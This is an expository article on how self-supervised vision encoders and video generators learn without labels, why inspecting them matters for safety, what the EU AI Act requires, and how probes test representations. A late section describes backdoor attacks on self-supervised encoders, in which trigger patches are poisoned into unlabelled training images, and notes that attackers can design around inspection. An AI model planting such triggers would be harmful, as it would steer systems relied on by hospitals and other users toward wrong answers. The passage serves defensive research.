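# Finding out what vision models trained without labels have learned: interpretability for safety and transparency

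## How vision models learn without labels, and what they turn out to be able to do

A vision model is a neural network that takes in or produces images or video. Interpretability is the study of what such a network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. For a long time, people told vision models what to learn by labelling their training images, so they knew, at least in principle, what the models had learned. Recent large vision models learn mostly from unlabelled images and video, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the models learned.

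A label is information that a person attaches to an image, such as the word "tiger" for the whole picture, a box around the animal, or an outline traced pixel by pixel. In supervised training, the network produces an answer for each image, and the training program compares that answer with the label to compute the loss, a number that measures the error. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss slightly. After many passes over ImageNet-1k, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories, the network can sort images into those categories.

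Labelling images is slow and expensive, and in some fields it is rarely done. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists histopathology (the study of tissue under the microscope), remote sensing and astronomy as fields that have plenty of images but often lack descriptions of them. Self-supervised learning avoids the need for labels by making the training target from the data. For example, a model can be trained to predict a hidden part of a photograph. The result is usually an encoder, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation.

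### The vision transformer and the frozen backbone

Most of the encoders described below are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a patch token. An image of 448 by 448 pixels with 14-pixel squares gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patch tokens. An additional token, the class token, summarizes the whole image. The tokens pass through a stack of layers (40 in the largest DINOv3 model). In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens. Every token produces a "query" and a "key", and the better one token's query matches another's key, the more information the first token takes from the second. By the last layer, a patch token describes its own square in the context of the rest of the image. Patch tokens are used for dense tasks, which need an answer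 for every location, such as outlining objects or estimating depth.

Developers usually reuse such an encoder as a backbone for many downstream tasks. They often keep it frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed while a small added component learns the task. *Overhead Wildlife Locator (OWL)* (2026), for example, describes a system that finds animals in aerial photographs using a frozen DINOv3 encoder. Other systems start from the pre-trained weights and train them further. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) lists the Depth Anything series and VGGT, two well-known tools for recovering three-dimensional structure, among those that benefit from DINO weights. Training for a specific task usually does use labels, though in much smaller numbers.

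### The training targets

Contrastive learning, which SimCLR made popular in 2020, starts with two copies of each image, each randomly cropped and recoloured. The loss falls when the representations of the two copies resemble each other and differ from those of the other images in the batch. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is −log[exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ)], where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, k runs over all copies in the batch except i, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar representations from dissimilar ones. Representing what the two copies share, which in most photographs is the object, lowers this loss, while representing their crop or colour does not.

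DINO, which Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, also rewards agreement between views but drops the comparison with other images. It uses a method called self-distillation, and *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. Two identically designed networks, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image. Each outputs a probability distribution over a large set of learned "prototypes", and the loss is the cross-entropy −Σ p_teacher log p_student. Training uses this loss to adjust only the student. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, θ_teacher ← λθ_teacher + (1 − λ)θ_student, with λ close to 1. The networks could agree simply by giving the same output for every image, so the method subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores (centring) and makes the teacher's distribution more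 peaked (sharpening). DINOv3 has about 256,000 prototypes for this image-level loss. They work rather like categories that nobody has defined or named.

Masked reconstruction works on a single image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives some of the image's patches and predicts the pixels of the rest. Fu and colleagues judge such models spatially faithful but comparatively weak when other systems use them with their weights frozen. This weakness makes sense because restoring pixels depends largely on texture. A hybrid called iBOT hides patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's representation of them instead of their pixels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine this patch-level loss with DINO's image-level one.

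The first V-JEPA, introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), took that idea further by learning only from predicting the representations of hidden video regions, which extend over both space and time. As in DINO, the targets come from a slowly averaged teacher, though *Rethinking JEPA* reports that a teacher frozen in advance is sufficient. V-JEPA 2 (2025) scaled the method to over a million hours of internet video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising actions from motion. With under 62 hours of additional unlabelled robot video, the same model could plan movements for real robot arms without training on the specific task. The choice of target still limits what a model can learn. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a JEPA model whose target is a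 single next frame cannot get instantaneous velocity from that target, whatever the encoder, because a single frame does not contain it.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a borderline case because nobody sorted its training images into categories, but people did write the captions. It applies the contrastive idea to images and captions, so that matching pairs end up close together and mismatched pairs far apart. Siméoni and colleagues class CLIP and its descendants as weakly supervised, and note that two recent ones, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, were each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs.

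Generators learn by producing images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes pictures from random numbers while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the training program has added to real images. Running it repeatedly, starting from pure noise, produces a new picture. Video generators extend these methods to sequences of frames. Most widely used generators also take a text prompt, which means they learned from captions too and, like CLIP, are to some extent borderline cases of learning without labels.

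The choice among these targets can affect performance even when models are the same size. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) offers a fairly clean comparison on outdoor scenes, varying only the pre-training objective while keeping encoder size and later training settings fixed. Segmentation scores differed by up to 4.7 points, with masked-image and self-supervised training ahead of caption matching. Combining targets doesn't always help. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026), adding pixel reconstruction to DINOv2's losses slightly improved five of six scores, while adding a diffusion-style denoising loss lowered three and left one unchanged. The training run was short, so these results may not hold at scale.

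### Abilities that no label asked for

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, in their 2021 report on foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses), expected that relying less on explicit annotation might bring progress on skills that supervised training had struggled to produce. The first striking example in vision came the same year, when Caron and colleagues plotted how strongly DINO's class token attended to each image patch. The patches that received the most attention traced the outline of the main object, even though the training had included no outlines, boxes or category names.

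Later work turned the observation into a test called unsupervised object discovery. An algorithm named TokenCut, which needs no training, links the patches of an image by the similarity of their representations and cuts the resulting graph in two. The score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which the group it finds matches the position of an annotated object. On the VOC 2007 photographs, Siméoni and colleagues measured 61.1 for a small DINO model and 66.1 for the largest DINOv3. SigLIP 2, which was trained with billions of captions, scored 20.5. The lack of labels alone does not explain the difference, because Web-DINO, a 7-billion-parameter model of the DINO family trained on uncurated data, scored only 26.1.

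The result also depends on which part of the network the features come from. Siméoni and colleagues used the final output of their largest model and tuned TokenCut's similarity threshold for each encoder. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the last layer's keys in smaller models, as the original method did, and got nearly the opposite ranking. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored far below DINO, with the Base-size DINOv3 at 42.5 on the same photographs. Damping a small set of directions in the representation that form patterns even on white noise raised that model's score to 68.1, which shows that the model already held information about objects that a common way of reading it out did not recover.

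DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, largely applies the DINO recipe at a much larger scale. The sizes below come from Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* for the first model, Siméoni and colleagues for the next two, and Fu and colleagues for LingBot-Vision, a 2026 successor from the robotics company Robbyant.

| Model | Year | Parameters (largest version) | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 2021 | 80 million | 1 million |
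| DINOv2 | 2023 | 1.1 billion | 142 million |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 6.7 billion | 1,689 million |
| LingBot-Vision | 2026 | 1.1 billion | 161 million |

Few applications run the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Meta used it as a fixed teacher to train smaller versions, with 21 million to about 800 million parameters, which are more practical to deploy.

DINOv3's features help match parts of an object across views and estimate depth, even though its training images carried no explicit three-dimensional information. In two photographs of the same object from different angles, for example, a patch on the handle in one should resemble the patch on the handle in the other more than any other patch. DINOv3 recovered 64.4% of such correspondences on the NAVI dataset, against 60.1% for DINOv2 and 49.4% for SigLIP 2. It also recovered 58.7% of correspondences between different objects of the same class on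 the SPair dataset. For depth, a single linear layer on the frozen patch tokens estimated distances in indoor scenes with a typical error of 0.31 metres, compared with 0.49 for SigLIP 2. That layer learned from measured depths, so the result shows only that depth information is easy to extract from the tokens, not that the model estimates depth by itself. DINOv3 can also follow an object through a video by patch similarity, although it trained on still images.

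These abilities were fragile during training. Siméoni and colleagues found that ImageNet classification kept improving throughout training, while segmentation began to decline after roughly 200,000 steps and, in the largest model, fell below its early level. The classification score alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. The representations of patches had begun to resemble those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture. The remedy, Gram anchoring, penalises the network for departing from an earlier version's pattern of similarities between patches. The penalty is ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖², where the rows of X_S and X_G are the normalised patch representations of the current and the earlier network. The representations can change without penalty as long as their similarities to one another stay the same.

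Several encoders from 2026 match or beat DINOv3 on some of these measures. Fu and colleagues trained LingBot-Vision to reconstruct the patches where its own teacher predicts an object boundary, and they report better depth accuracy on the NYU indoor scenes than the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth error of 0.307 on those scenes, about the same as DINOv3's 0.309, and a robot grasping success rate 20 points above that of V-JEPA 2's robot version. Caption-trained models have caught up as well. *TIPSv2* (2026) reports beating DINOv3 on four of six tests at the same model size. All of these comparisons come from the newer models' developers, but the *TIPSv2* result still suggests that dense abilities are not exclusive to label-free training.

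Generators have shown a different kind of unplanned ability. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (September 2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on tasks that they say it was neither trained nor adapted for. They gave the model a first frame and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. To find edges, for instance, they instructed it to turn all edges into black outlines and make the objects fade away. Across 18,384 videos, they examined 62 tasks informally and measured performance on seven.

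Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. It separated the objects in simple photographs about as well as Google's image editor Nano Banana did, and in 5 × 5 mazes it moved a circle to the goal without crossing walls in 78% of cases, up from 14% for Veo 2. On visual analogies that required a reflection or a rotation, it did worse than chance. These figures are generous because each counts the best of ten attempts, and those for edges and objects also use the best frame. A language model in the system also rewrites the prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues concede that it probably solved some of the tasks, including Sudoku. They found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes and a few other key tasks from the image alone, which makes it more likely that the video model solved those tasks itself. They also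 argue that the scores are lower bounds, because a better prompt might raise them. The wording and look of the task did affect the results. Object separation rose from 0.66 to 0.74 when the instruction asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because so much existing footage uses green screens.

### What "without labels" does not mean

The green screen is one example of how people's habits enter a model through the footage they make. Lao (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that models trained without labels are still supervised by people, who select the data, frame the photographs and choose the training target.

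The way people frame photographs gives a model a strong hint about what counts as an object, even before anyone curates the images. A person who photographs a tiger puts it in the middle. Lao ran ordinary image searches for "tiger" and "cup" and got centred tigers in standard poses and cups whose handles tended to point right. Contrastive learning and DINO rely on this framing because they assume that two crops of an image show the same thing. That assumption is reasonable for a portrait of a tiger but doubtful for a street, where one crop may show a bicycle and the other a shop window. Choosing the random alterations used in training also involves judgement, since mirroring an image does no harm for most objects but reverses the meaning of some road signs.

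As evidence, Lao plots the ImageNet accuracy of DINO-family models against the amount of training data. Accuracy rises with more object-centred images but drops when the added images are more generic scenes. Lao interprets this as a mismatch between the data and the training target, because the loss still penalises disagreement between crops that no longer show the same thing. This is plausible, but ImageNet also consists of centred objects, so some of the drop may only reflect training images that look less like the test images.

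DINOv3's data experiments point to the same conclusion. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and trained one model on the raw pool and another on their curated mixture, for 200,000 steps each. Accuracy on ImageNet was 84.8% with the raw data and 87.2% with the mixture. On iNaturalist, which tests telling species apart, it rose from 70.1% to 87.0%, and landmark retrieval in Paris rose from 63.3 to 85.9. The raw pool was enough to train a good general classifier, and curation helped most with fine distinctions. Part of the curation was retrieving images similar to those in chosen research datasets. Fu and colleagues did the same for LingBot-Vision, and their chosen datasets include NYU-Depth v2, which also supplies the indoor scenes for their best depth result. The pre-training used no depth measurements, but some of its images were selected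 because they resembled images in the dataset used for that test.

Lao accepts that every learning system depends on human choices, but not that this makes the distinction mere semantics. He also accepts that biases which suit the target data are worth exploiting, and that some useful structure in images, such as geometry and the independent motion of objects, does not depend on human preference. He asks for disclosure of where the data came from, who filtered it and how, and which alterations the training treats as irrelevant. Calling a photographer's habits "supervision" may stretch the word, since centring a dog in a photo does not tell the network which pixels belong to the dog. But it is still hard to tell where a model's abilities come from. Lao examined 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found growing reliance on models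 that others had pre-trained, with a few families such as DINO and CLIP accounting for a large share. A property attributed to a new method may therefore have come from the pre-trained model it uses.

The same caution applies when examining the backbone itself. One in ten of DINOv3's training batches contained only ImageNet-1k images. People had collected these images by category, and more than a hundred of the thousand categories are dog breeds. Training did not use the labels, but they had guided which images were selected. A researcher who finds that DINOv3 distinguishes terriers from spaniels therefore cannot conclude that the distinction arose without human help.

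## Why safety and transparency are said to require looking inside

Nobody wrote down what DINOv3 should learn, yet other developers build applications on it. The argument that somebody should therefore look inside such models has five premises. They recur in technical papers and policy documents, though rarely all in one place:

1. Training without labels leaves no list of what the model has learned.
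2. Tests measure only the properties that someone thought to test.
3. Many applications share one backbone, so a fault in the backbone can spread to all of them.
4. Some of these applications, such as diagnosis and driving, can injure people when they fail.
5. Inspection can find faults that tests miss.

Several of these premises apply just as well to models trained with labels, and none of them is true without qualification.

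### The missing list of labels

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in their report on foundation models that researchers lack a clear understanding of what such models can do, because so many abilities emerge without anyone having designed them. Siméoni and colleagues, who developed DINOv3, present much the same fact as an advantage. They describe self-supervised features as free of bias toward any particular task, and therefore as a versatile base for many applications.

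Even for a supervised network, a list of labels describes what the outputs should mean, not what the network has learned. BIFOLD, a machine learning institute in Berlin, gives the example of a network that recognises horses by a watermark on the photographs in its article *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. This is a Clever Hans effect, a correct output reached through an irrelevant cue. The label "horse" was right every time, but it did not show that the network was relying on the watermark.

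When a vision model is trained with labels, an examiner can compute its error rate for each category and see which categories it confuses. A model trained without labels produces a representation, which has no correct value to compare it with. Researchers can still use the training target and the choice of images to predict some of what the model probably learned, for example that a model trained to match two crops of an image will keep whatever the crops usually share.

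### What tests can measure

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that cross-validation, the usual evaluation, cannot detect a model that is right for the wrong reasons. In cross-validation, researchers train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. If every X-ray from one hospital carries a printed mark, and that hospital treats most of the sick patients, the mark predicts illness in both parts, so a model that relies on it will score well. Its reliance on the mark would show only on images from elsewhere or images with the mark removed.

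This is a good argument for more varied tests, but it doesn't yet favour inspection. DINOv3's developers used a second test to catch the decline in its segmentation during training. Even in the X-ray case that Kauffmann and colleagues describe, separating the error rates by image source reveals the fault. They claim that inspection found it without a record of those sources or a particular diagnostic task. That is a practical advantage, because such records are easy to lose when people merge and republish datasets.

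Inspection has a similar limit, because someone must choose which images to examine and recognise when a highlighted region is irrelevant. Printed text on a chest X-ray is easy to recognise as a false cue, but a slight difference in contrast between two scanners is harder, and an examiner who knows little radiology might mistake it for a sign of disease.

### One fault, many applications

Bommasani and colleagues warned that a foundation model passes its defects on to every model adapted from it, and BIFOLD calls widely reused models a "single point of failure". But how far a fault spreads depends on the kind of fault.

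When a developer adds a component g to a frozen encoder f, the application's output for an image x is g(f(x)). If two scans x₁ and x₂ differ in a way that matters for diagnosis but the encoder gives both the same representation, f(x₁) = f(x₂), then g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)) for any g. Training g cannot recover the distinction unless the developer also retrains the encoder.

The encoder may instead keep the relevant information but give great prominence to something irrelevant, such as printed text. The added component can learn to ignore the text if its training images include enough exceptions to the usual pairing of text and diagnosis. A few hundred images from one or two hospitals may not include enough. Kauffmann and colleagues report both problems, which they call suppression and amplification. Suppression affects every application that needs the lost information, while amplification causes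 harm only where the irrelevant feature helps predict the label in the downstream data.

A property that is a fault in one application can be useful in another. Strong sensitivity to text, for example, helps a program that sorts scanned documents. This makes it harder to decide where to make repairs. Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the shared model, since downstream developers would otherwise have to repeat the work for each new task, and they note that a known flaw can persist because retraining a foundation model is expensive. But removing sensitivity to text from a shared encoder also removes it from the document sorter. Publishing the results of an inspection and letting each user decide what to do would avoid this problem, but it would leave the work to the users.

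### High stakes and the value of inspection

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists safety components in transport infrastructure and in robot-assisted surgery among its high-risk examples. One reason it gives for regulating AI is that people often cannot find out why a system made a particular decision. Kauffmann and colleagues point to misdiagnosis and to manufacturing defects that automated inspection misses.

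The premise already holds in medicine, at least in research. UNI and Virchow, two tissue-slide encoders published in 2024, both use DINOv2's training method, and other researchers use them as backbones for cancer detection. The evidence for driving is thinner so far, because the outdoor-scene comparison in the GOOSE challenge used a research benchmark, not a vehicle on the road. High stakes also justify stronger assurance of every kind, including larger trials and human review, so the premise supports inspection only if inspection adds something to those measures.

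The best evidence that inspecting a model can work comes from Kauffmann and colleagues, who traced similarity judgements by several encoders to printed text, logos and bystanders, and then recovered lost accuracy by removing the features responsible for one of these cues. That recovery suggests that the explanation had identified a real cause. Their image encoders were ResNet-50s, an older convolutional design, so the result leaves open how well inspection works on a transformer with billions of parameters.

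Researchers who build the tools can be more cautious. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who studied sparse autoencoders on vision models, names auditing and control as two motivations of the field but describes using the autoencoders' features to audit models as largely speculative. A feature that responds to pictures of pies may play no part in classifying pies, and only an experiment that changes the feature can show whether it does. Inspection can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real faults.

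### What is special about training without labels

Supervised models learn irrelevant cues too. One such cue that Kauffmann and colleagues found in CLIP was a logo on garbage trucks, and they acknowledge that earlier work had found supervised networks relying on such logos. Reusing trained networks also predates self-supervision. PatchCore, a manufacturing-defect detector they also examined, takes its features from a network that other researchers had trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

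They argue that models trained without labels pick up irrelevant cues for a different reason than supervised models do. A supervised model usually picks up such a cue because the data link it with a label. In the encoders they studied, much of the problem came from the training method, which favours whatever helps to match two crops or to match an image with its caption. If they are right, collecting more images of the same kind will not remove the problem, and models with the same training target are likely to share certain flaws. The argument is based on a handful of models, and the differences between them fit it well, since CLIP responded to the logo and the models trained on crops did not.

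What counts as irrelevant is fairly clear for a supervised classifier, which has an intended task, but for a general encoder it depends on applications that may not exist yet. The people who train the encoder are also usually not the people who validate the finished product, so each group can reasonably assume that the other has checked the encoder. Reuse and divided responsibility would be problems for a model trained with labels too, but they are worse without labels, because the labels would have been the only description of purpose that came with the model.

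### Two objections

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without indicating whether the model responded to the shape of the heart, to fluid or to an artefact of the scanner. The doctor is left to guess, and often guesses in the model's favour. The paper recommends thorough validation on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and warns against making explanation a condition for clinical use. Medicine already accepts some drugs because trials showed that they worked, before anyone fully understood how.

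Their argument, though, is about the explanation shown to a doctor for one decision. An engineer who examines an encoder before release can look at thousands of images, form a hypothesis about a false cue and test it. The comparison with drugs also fails for encoders. A drug trial tests a stated use in a stated group of patients, but an encoder has no single use, and its developer cannot run trials for applications that other people will invent. Validation also covers only the conditions under which it took place. For example, Kauffmann and colleagues found that a defect detector missed more faults after a software change made its images cleaner.

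Inspection cannot replace validation, because only validation gives an error rate. Each application also needs its own validation. The two work best together when inspection suggests which groups of patients or types of image the validation should cover separately.

Rudin (2019) makes a different objection in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. An explanation of an opaque model is an approximation, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. If the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, the user does not know when. Rudin recommends models whose reasoning people can follow directly, and disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

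The usual reply is that this works best with data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous convictions. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Rudin's example for images is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of it with stored prototypes, so a user can see which beak in the training set resembled this one. This makes the final step understandable, but these networks typically compute the resemblance with features from a pre-trained backbone, and they don't explain why the backbone produces similar features for two beaks.

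Rudin's objection changes what an examiner should aim for. An application that uses a short list of named, tested features from an encoder would be easier to check than one that uses the whole representation with a heat map added afterwards. Researchers would have to test whether they can extract such features reliably, and measure how much the simplified model differs from the original.

### Four separate worries

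People who call for transparency in vision models often have different dangers in mind, and evidence about one says little about the others.

Most of the argument above is about unintended cues. These cues arise by accident and affect accuracy, and a test with the right images will expose them.

Undisclosed abilities are things a model can do that its documentation omits, possibly because the developer doesn't know about them. An encoder for medical scans might allow someone to infer a patient's sex or ethnicity, and an encoder for photographs might reveal where a picture was taken. The encoder may still be perfectly accurate on its intended task, so an accuracy test would not reveal these abilities. According to the European Commission's summary, the EU AI Act prohibits biometric categorisation that deduces certain protected characteristics. But the prohibition applies to the practice of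 categorising people, so an encoder probably does not breach it merely because its representation contains the information.

An examiner looking for such an ability usually needs images of people together with their ethnicity or health status, which European law strictly protects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows providers and deployers of AI systems and models to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct harmful bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The permission does not cover examining a model only to learn what it can infer, so an examiner would have to connect the ability with a possible harm to people's rights, health or safety.

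A third danger is that a model retains particular training images closely enough for someone to recognise or recover them, which raises privacy and copyright questions. Both encoders and generators can do this to some degree, even when they do not rely on false cues.

Unlike all of these, a backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants on purpose. It appears only when an image contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch chosen by the attacker. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* that an attacker could plant one by adding a trigger to a small fraction of the unlabelled training images. The methods they attacked train an encoder to match altered copies of an image, so if the trigger repeatedly appears with one kind of object, the encoder learns to associate the two. The attacker can later add the trigger to an unrelated picture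 to steer the finished system toward the wrong answer, while the model still performs well on test images without the trigger.

Saha and colleagues argue that self-supervised learning makes backdoor attacks more practical, since nobody can check hundreds of millions of unlabelled images for poisoned ones. An attacker can also target the pre-trained encoder directly, as *BadEncoder* (2021) describes, whereas earlier backdoor attacks had to compromise the training of the downstream classifier. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) treats both poisoned images placed on the internet and direct interference with training as threats to anyone who downloads an encoder from an unverified source. A hospital that downloads a compromised encoder could acquire the backdoor even if it trains its own classifier on clean scans.

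These are demonstrations by researchers and do not show how often such attacks occur. They are still the clearest case of a fault that ordinary tests miss, because a test set of any size cannot reveal the behaviour if it lacks the trigger. They are also the hardest case for inspection, because an attacker who knows the examiner's methods can try to design around them, whereas no one is trying to hide a false cue.

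### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, obliges providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, to make its operation transparent enough for deployers, who use it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover:

- the intended purpose, and the accuracy and robustness that users can expect;
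- known and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training data;
- where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information that helps to explain its output.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* reproduces the explanatory passage behind Article 13, which has the more ambitious aim of enabling deployers to understand how a system works. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. A provider could probably satisfy Article 13 with careful testing and good documentation, without anyone examining the backbone. But if an examiner finds a false cue, it becomes a known circumstance that the provider must disclose in the instructions. That gives providers some reason not to inspect the backbone, although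 they must also disclose circumstances they should have foreseen.

Article 15 of the Act is more relevant to the concerns about backdoors. It requires high-risk systems to have suitable defences against attacks on their training data, and it explicitly covers attacks on pre-trained components. It does not prescribe a method for finding such attacks.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt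 until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer could therefore launch a diagnostic tool in July 2028 and keep selling the same model without meeting Article 13.

The rules also cover fewer vision systems than "high-risk" suggests. For medical devices, the European Union's Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Article 13 and related requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by August 2027. Quality control with no safety function does not make a system high-risk, so the rules exclude many factory defect detectors. Cars fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I, so vehicle approval law governs them and Article 13 does not apply directly. Software that manages road traffic can still count as high-risk under Annex III.

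A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, and it is uncertain whether an encoder counts as one. The European Commission interprets the term in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model meets the indicative criterion if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. DINOv3 generates none of these, so it does not meet the criterion however much computation its training used.

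The Commission adds that a model below the compute threshold may still qualify if it shows significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks competently. DINOv3's developers describe its versatility in somewhat similar terms. But an encoder outputs only lists of numbers and needs an added component for most tasks, so it arguably performs few tasks by itself. The guidelines most likely do not cover a pure encoder, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

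Oddly, this means that the provider of a large text-to-video model must normally tell downstream developers where its training data came from and how it was curated, while the provider of an encoder inside a diagnostic tool probably has no such duty under the same chapter. That disclosure is close to what Lao asks for. Even for generators, the basic obligations concern documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training content, and providers of open-source models may be exempt from part of the documentation.

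Medical device regulators have mostly asked for evidence of performance. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator issued joint principles for machine learning, which call for test data independent of the training data, study participants who represent the intended patients, and testing under clinically relevant conditions. A 2024 joint document on transparency asks manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Both documents are guidance, and their emphasis is closer to that of Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam than to a requirement to examine the model's internal workings.

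### Questions and methods

An examiner who looks inside the model has to choose a method that fits the question. The table includes external validation because some safety questions can't be answered by looking inside the model.

| Question | Method | What the method cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the representation contain a given property, such as a patient's sex? | Train a probe to read it out | Whether any application uses the property, or whether a stronger probe would find what this one missed |
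| Has the encoder retained particular training images? | Compare its behaviour on images it trained on with its behaviour on similar images it did not | That images outside the test, or a better attack, would give the same result |
| Why does the encoder treat two images as similar? | Attribute the similarity score to parts of both images | Which property of a highlighted part mattered: its shape, colour or texture |
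| Which recurring patterns make up the representation? | Split it into features with a sparse autoencoder | That the list is complete, or that the model itself computes with these features |
| What does a feature respond to, in words? | Match it with text, or caption the images that activate it most | That the name is neither too broad nor too narrow |
| Does a feature affect the output? | Intervene by switching it off or strengthening it | That the effect is the same for other images and at other strengths |
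| Which components carry out a computation together? | Trace a circuit and test its parts by intervention | That the model uses the same circuit on other kinds of image |
| Does the encoder contain a backdoor? | Search for small patterns that give unrelated images nearly the same representation | That no other kind of trigger exists |
| Does a generator reproduce its training images? | Generate many samples and compare them with the training set | That untested prompts are safe |
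| Does an explanation reflect the model at all? | Randomise the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes | That an explanation which passes is correct |
| How often does the finished system fail, and for whom? | Validate it on data from elsewhere, separately for each group | Why it fails, or how it will behave under conditions that the data lack |

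## Testing what information a representation holds

A probe is a small model trained to read one chosen property out of a frozen representation. To find out whether a chest X-ray encoder represents the patient's sex, for example, an examiner would take these steps:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that the test cannot change what it holds.
2. Run it on X-rays of patients whose sex is on record, and store the representation h of each image.
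3. Use some of the patients to train a linear classifier that predicts sex from h.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the other patients.
5. Repeat the test on baselines, such as an untrained network of the same design.

The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where p is the estimated probability that the patient is female. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a property with more than two values, the formula becomes softmax(Ah + b), where A has one row of weights for each value. Training adjusts only the weights and constants, so the probe can succeed only if a flat boundary separates the groups reasonably well. Steps 3 and 4 need to use different patients, because a probe tested on a new X-ray of a patient it was trained on could succeed by recognising that patient.

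### What the baselines show

Suppose half the patients are women, and the probe predicts sex correctly for 95% of patients, compared with 70% when the same probe is used on an untrained network, whose parameters are still random. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Pre-training does not account for the 20 points between 50% and 70%. X-rays show the outline of the body, a random network passes on much of its input in scrambled form, and the probe learns from the labels which parts to use. The 25 points between 70% and 95% show that pre-training made sex easier to read, though the encoder may only have learned about body shape in general. The probe may miss the last 5 points because the encoder lost the information in those cases or holds it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read, or because the records are wrong.

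The measured gap between a trained network and an untrained one depends on how carefully the probe on the untrained network is fitted. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed a DINOv3 model for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The probe accounted for 88% of the variation in position, against 33% for a probe on an untrained copy. Both probes used the same fixed penalty on large weights, which put the untrained network at a disadvantage. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained network's score to 66%. Kutluozen and colleagues also caution, on mathematical grounds, that a random network with enough outputs allows a linear readout of almost any smooth property.

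Simple measurements are another useful baseline. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) uses a pathology encoder's representations to predict gene activity in breast tumours. For one group of genes, these predictions had a correlation of 0.493 with the true values, while predictions from the proportions of tissue types in the sample had a correlation of 0.469, a difference small enough to be chance. The encoder clearly outperformed tissue proportions on three other groups, but 54 cell-count features came within 0.085 of its correlation on every group.

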